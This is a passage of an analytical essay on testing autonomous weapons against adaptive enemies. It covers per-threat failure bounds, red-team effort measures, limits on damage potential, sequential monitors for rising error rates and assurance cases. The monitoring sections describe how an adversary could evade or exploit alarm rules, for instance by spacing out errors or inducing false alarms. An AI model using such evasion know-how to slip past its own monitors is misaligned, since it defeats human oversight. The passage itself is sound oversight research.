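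Some opponents might try to bring another country into the war by causing a weapon to attack a neutral airliner or a radar belonging to a nuclear-armed neighbour. The opponent could also be a government outside the war that wants to discredit the weapon or the country that uses it.

Officials therefore need to consider the enemy's motives separately for each kind of error. The same government might try hard to cause friendly fire, not care whether a munition hits an empty barn, and work to keep the weapon away from its schools. These motives can also change during a war. A government that protects its civilians in the first month may be desperate enough by the sixth to put missile launchers in a schoolyard.

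## What can still be claimed against an opponent who adapts

If testers cannot predict what the enemy will do, they cannot put a useful upper bound on a weapon's overall failure rate in war. They can still make narrower claims about how the weapon performs against the threats they have tried, or against a given amount of effort by an attacker. They can also bound the damage a failure could cause without estimating how likely a failure is.

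### A limit for each listed threat

Testers do not have to guess how often the enemy will use each countermeasure. They can list the threats they know of, such as GPS jamming, decoys, painted vehicles and false radar tracks, and test the weapon against each one separately. They then report the highest of the upper bounds. If pᵢ is the failure rate under threat i and wᵢ is the share of engagements in which the enemy uses it, then

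wartime failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ the largest pᵢ

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. (Ordinary conditions count as one entry on the list.) This holds whatever the shares are, so it still holds if the enemy switches entirely to the threat that works best.

The cost is that every threat needs its own full set of trials. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 clean trials per threat. Testing each threat at 95% confidence is enough if the programme reports only the worst result. If the failure rate under some threat is above the limit, the weapon has at most a 5% chance of passing that threat's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. A programme that wants 95% confidence that all the separate bounds are right at once needs ln(20k)/b trials for each of k threats, where b is the limit:

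| Entries on the list | Clean trials if only the worst bound counts | Clean trials if every bound must hold at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 530,000 |
| 20 | 600,000 | 1.2 million |
| 210 (20 threats and every pair of them) | 6.3 million | 17.5 million |

The last row matters because an enemy can jam a munition and show it a decoy at the same time. If the programme can run only 30,000 trials and has ten threats to cover, each gets 3,000, and the worst bound is 1 in 1,000.

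The calculation also assumes testers have the right mix of situations within each threat. "Decoys" could mean thousands of different objects, and the enemy will use whichever fools the weapon most often. Testers can narrow the entry, for instance to one model of inflatable tank seen from above in daylight, but then they need many more entries.

The weapon has had no trials against a threat that is not on the list, so the upper bound on its failure rate under that threat is 100%, however well it did against everything else. Palia and colleagues likewise point out that a finite set of tests of an AI product cannot cover every attack an adaptive adversary might try. A list is still worth having, because the enemy then has to come up with something new, which takes work.

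### Measuring the attacker's effort

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring a system's security by the effort an attacker spends before the first breach. Reliability engineers record how long a system runs before it fails, but a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so its running time reveals little about how well it would resist an attack. The effort would include time, money, the attacker's skill and experience, and anything learned beforehand by practising on another system. An owner could then state the average effort a breach requires, or the chance that the system resists a given amount of effort.

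For a weapon, the breach would be a catastrophic engagement error caused deliberately. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, could try to cause one on a test range with unarmed munitions, and each hour of work would be an exposure unit. Suppose ten people work 40 hours a week for 15 weeks and never succeed. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 6,000, or 1 in 2,000, on that chance. An equally skilled enemy who spends 100 hours trying would then have at most about a 5% chance of success.

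A serious enemy will spend far longer than that. Twenty engineers working for a year put in about 40,000 hours, and at one success per 2,000 hours they could expect 20 successes, so the test offers no reassurance about them. Showing that they would have at most a 5% chance of success takes 58 hours of red-team work for every hour they spend, or about 2.3 million hours in total, which is a year's work for nearly 1,200 people.

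The chance of success probably also changes from hour to hour. Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which would lower the chance over time, but also to learn about the system, which would raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but the researchers thought only experiments could show whether they do. If learning matters more, a long test can be badly misleading, because a red team that stops at 6,000 hours will miss a fault that takes 7,000 hours of study to find.

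Without the assumption of a constant chance, the 6,000-hour exercise is a single trial. One team failed, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed in the same time is 95%. Ten separate teams working 600 hours each would be more informative. If all ten failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed within 600 hours would be 26%, provided that the teams did not all try the same obvious tricks.

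Skill is even harder to measure than time. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot that planned to recruit 10 to 15 computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 workstations while other people used it normally. The researchers chose students of similar expertise because they had no easy way to account for differences in expertise when measuring effort. The pilot was mainly meant to test whether such experiments were feasible. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) later described two experiments on measuring effort and the attacker's rewards.

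A foreign intelligence service may have a captured weapon, several years to study it, and better radar engineers than the red team. But the programme can give its red team the source code, the design documents and as many engagements as it likes, which few enemies will have. Nobody can calculate which side's advantages matter more, and the programme shouldn't assume they cancel out, so it should report the red team's skills and access as well as the hours it worked.

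Knowing how much effort an opponent needed to cause the first error also doesn't help us estimate how many errors will follow. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some weaknesses, once found, allow many breaches with little further effort, and that an attacker can sell what she has learned. For example, an army might spend a year discovering how to make a munition attack the wrong ship, then teach its allies the method in an afternoon.

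### Limiting the damage instead of the probability

A limit on the harm a failure can do can hold however clever the enemy is. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before anyone could correct it. This harm depends on the weapon's armament, how quickly it attacks, how many munitions it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes.

Three weapons that attack radars could carry the same seeker and make the same mistake, but they differ in how likely they are to find a wrong target and how many they could hit. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has a better chance of finding a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A drone with several missiles could roam for 8 to 24 hours and hit a wrong target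 with each missile.

Weapons with identical software are likely to share a fault, so the calculation has to cover all those in use at once:

most wrong engagements = weapons in use × munitions per weapon

largest loss of life = the smaller of (wrong engagements × deaths per munition) and (people within reach)

Suppose an army releases 2,000 drones, each carrying four munitions, over a region of a million people, and each munition can kill at most 30 people. A more cautious commander sends 20 drones, each carrying one munition, over a stretch of sea where civilian vessels carry at most 150 people.

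| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in use at once | 2,000 | 20 |
| Munitions per drone | 4 | 1 |
| Most wrong engagements | 8,000 | 20 |
| Most deaths those munitions could cause | 240,000 | 600 |
| People within reach | 1,000,000 | 150 |
| Largest possible loss of life | 240,000 | 150 |

Both totals are worst cases, not forecasts. The limits reduce the largest possible loss by a factor of 1,600, even if the enemy makes every engagement go wrong. If an operator could reliably halt all 2,000 drones after their first shots, that alone would cut the maximum number of wrong engagements from 8,000 to 2,000.

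The claim assumes that the enemy cannot remove the limits. Some are very hard to remove, since jamming a drone cannot give it more munitions or fuel. A geographic boundary is weaker if the drone navigates by GPS, because false signals could lead it out of the permitted area and towards a town.

Restrictions on target type are even weaker when the weapon enforces them with the same recogniser that might misidentify the target. A seeker that detects only radar emissions provides a stronger restriction because it cannot home in on a bus that emits no radar signal, but an enemy could still put a radar transmitter beside a clinic.

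Counting munitions also does little to limit escalation. A single missile can bring down an airliner with hundreds of people aboard, and a single strike on a nuclear site could widen a war. The cap covers only one mission, so a hundred missions that each put a different 150 people at risk could kill 15,000, unless somebody checks what happened on each mission before allowing the next.

Such limits also make the weapon less useful. Twenty munitions will not stop an armoured division, and a ship's gun with only a few rounds may run out during a massed attack. One compromise is to relax the limits gradually. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends that militaries certify and switch on only some of a weapon's functions at first and continue testing the rest, much as hospitals give trainee doctors more responsibility over time. Early missions would then provide evidence while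 mistakes could do relatively little harm.

### Monitoring the weapon in service

Engagements in a war test the weapon under real conditions, including any countermeasures the enemy had withheld until then. Analysts can use the results to run a monitor, which is a rule for raising an alarm when the failure rate seems to have risen.

Checking an ordinary statistical test after every engagement would not work, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) simulated 100 comparisons in which nothing had changed. Two standard tests, set to a 5% error rate and repeated after every pair of observations, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A test designed for continuous checking raised none. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored evaluations of language models. On its two datasets, a common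 test applied repeatedly gave false alarms on 75% and 67% of unchanged streams, compared with 3% for a monitor designed for repeated checking.

Such monitors limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often analysts look. One way to build one is to keep a score that starts at 1. Suppose the weapon's normal failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and analysts want to know if it rises to 1 in 100. After each engagement they multiply the score by the probability of the result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the normal rate:

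after an error: multiply by 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100

after a clean engagement: multiply by 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 0.99

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the rate has risen. If the rate has not risen, the game is at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Analysts who raise the alarm when the score reaches 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

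*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of observations before an alarm, which is the logarithm of the alarm level divided by the average information in each observation. At the higher rate, that information is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0362

so the formula gives ln 20 / 0.0362, or about 83 engagements. An exact calculation gives about 120, because the score rises only when an error occurs and usually overshoots 20 when it does. About 80% of the time, the first error raises the alarm.

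This is the delay if the enemy acts as soon as monitoring begins. A good record before then would make the monitor much slower. If the weapon has first been through 10,000 engagements at its normal error rate, the score will be almost zero, and it will take about 2,700 more engagements and 27 errors to reach 20.

The remedy is to let the test start afresh. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes starting a new test at every observation and raising the alarm when any of them does. A simple version never lets the score fall below 1. In an endless run, such a monitor will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so statisticians judge it by the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change. These are the figures for the weapon:

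| Alarm rule | Average engagements before a rise to 1 in 100 raises an alarm | Average engagements between false alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 100 | 10,000 |
| Score of 1,000 (usually two errors within about 230 engagements) | 210 | 440,000 |

The second rule lets about two errors happen before the alarm, compared with the 100 that an undetected rise would cause over 10,000 engagements. It also works no matter when the change comes. *E-detectors* (2022) allows the moment of change to depend on earlier results, as it would if an enemy chose it, but its analysis of delays typically assumes that the later results are independent of the earlier ones. An enemy who learned the rule might do better by spacing out the errors. Singh proves that a suitable monitor can limit the excess errors that even an adaptive opponent can cause, provided that outcome reports are trustworthy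 and an alarm permanently ends the system's authorisation.

Reliable reports are hard to get in a war. If the force notices only one error in five, a rise to 1 in 100 looks like a rise to 1 in 500. The second rule then takes about 1,750 engagements to raise an alarm, by which time the weapon has made about 17 errors. If nobody can see what the munitions hit, there may be no alarm. The proposed incident repository would help only with errors that people report.

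Late damage reports have a similar effect. At 100 engagements a day, a ten-day delay in assessing damage adds 1,000 engagements and, at the higher error rate, ten errors.

Analysts could use software to estimate which engagements went wrong before the reports arrive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes such a monitor for AI models. Its limit on false alarms could fail if conditions shifted towards the rare cases that look like errors but are not. Such a shift would be unlikely in ordinary use, but an enemy might bring it about to get a good weapon withdrawn.

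Change detectors can also raise false alarms because their assumptions about normal data are wrong. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), this happened in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tried. In the same work, an automatic response to a monitor's alarms caused damage. A military that withdrew an air-defence weapon after every alarm could leave its troops exposed for no reason.

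But an alarm prevents errors only if someone acts on it. At 1,000 engagements a day, the second rule takes about five hours to detect the rise. If headquarters then needs two days to withdraw the weapon, the weapon will make another 20 errors. Scharre notes that Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall. A commander under attack may also refuse to give up the only weapon that is working. Before the war, the programme therefore has to decide who can withdraw authorisation, how quickly the order will reach the weapons, and what the troops will use instead.

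### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

These claims rest on different kinds of evidence, and an official has to judge them together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current military testing can support an assurance case, a written argument that links evidence to a claim. The study draws on 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on interviews with about a dozen experts.

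Their subject is AI that helps commanders plan and allocate forces, pursuing goals over many steps with tools and memory. This AI is not itself a weapon, but a drone that plans its own route and chooses its own targets would raise many of the same problems.

The review found that established methods rest on eight assumptions that such systems weaken. One is that test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system. Richard and colleagues imagine software that tracks ships for a naval force and keeps its own inferences from one watch to the next. Its behaviour can change as these accumulate, but nobody repeats the tests because the software version is the same. A programme can therefore carry out every required test and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave in the field as it did in the tests.

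Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. A programme might claim that a system is fit for one role in stated conditions, or that testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final result looks acceptable, as when a munition strays outside its area and then correctly holds its fire. It could also measure how much the system's behaviour varies between identical runs, or have a separate checker block forbidden actions before they happen.

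Developers of automated cars can specify the weather, roads and speeds their cars are designed for, but Richard and colleagues warn that a contested military setting is hard to describe this way. This is the problem of unlisted threats again, and an assurance case does not solve it.

They also propose that evidence should expire under stated conditions and that a named person or body should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Fielding would become "a continuing act" instead of a single decision. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, periodically replay some of the live inputs through it, and compare its behavior with that of the system now in service. It is still an open question how much difference should end the approval.

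The review has important limits. Classified programmes may already do better than the public documents suggest. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of systems and methods, without testing any system. Many of the remedies are new and unproven in military use. The review also did not address how to show that human operators can supervise such systems effectively.

For a munition that hunts ships, an assurance case might claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 under each of 12 listed threats, based on 36,000 trials without a failure. It would also need an argument that the ships in the trials resembled those the munition will meet. Supporting evidence could include a red team that had the source code and found no way to cause a failure in 6,000 hours, and the case could set a limit of 20 munitions in flight at once. The approval might expire after two confirmed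 errors, any retraining of the recogniser, or an intelligence report of a new jammer. The case should state that there is no evidence about the failure rate under unlisted threats.

Critics can object that such a document makes that entry easier to hide. A busy official may conclude from two hundred well-organised pages that somebody has measured the failure rate, when the pages contain only reasons to expect it to be low. Because Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical limit, a persuasive argument might be enough to satisfy it. Palia and colleagues see the same danger in the evaluation record they propose for AI products, which they say could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing it rather than for reasoning well.

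Their reply is to design the record so that gaps are visible. Important entries should link to evidence reviewers can inspect, and "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence" should be acceptable answers. The record should preserve reviewers' disagreements and name whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty. This seems to answer the objection well if the reviewers are independent and have time to follow the links. Putting every number on the first page, with its exposure unit and main assumption, would also help, so that an official could not approve an air-defence weapon without seeing "not assessed" beside "friendly aircraft under jamming".
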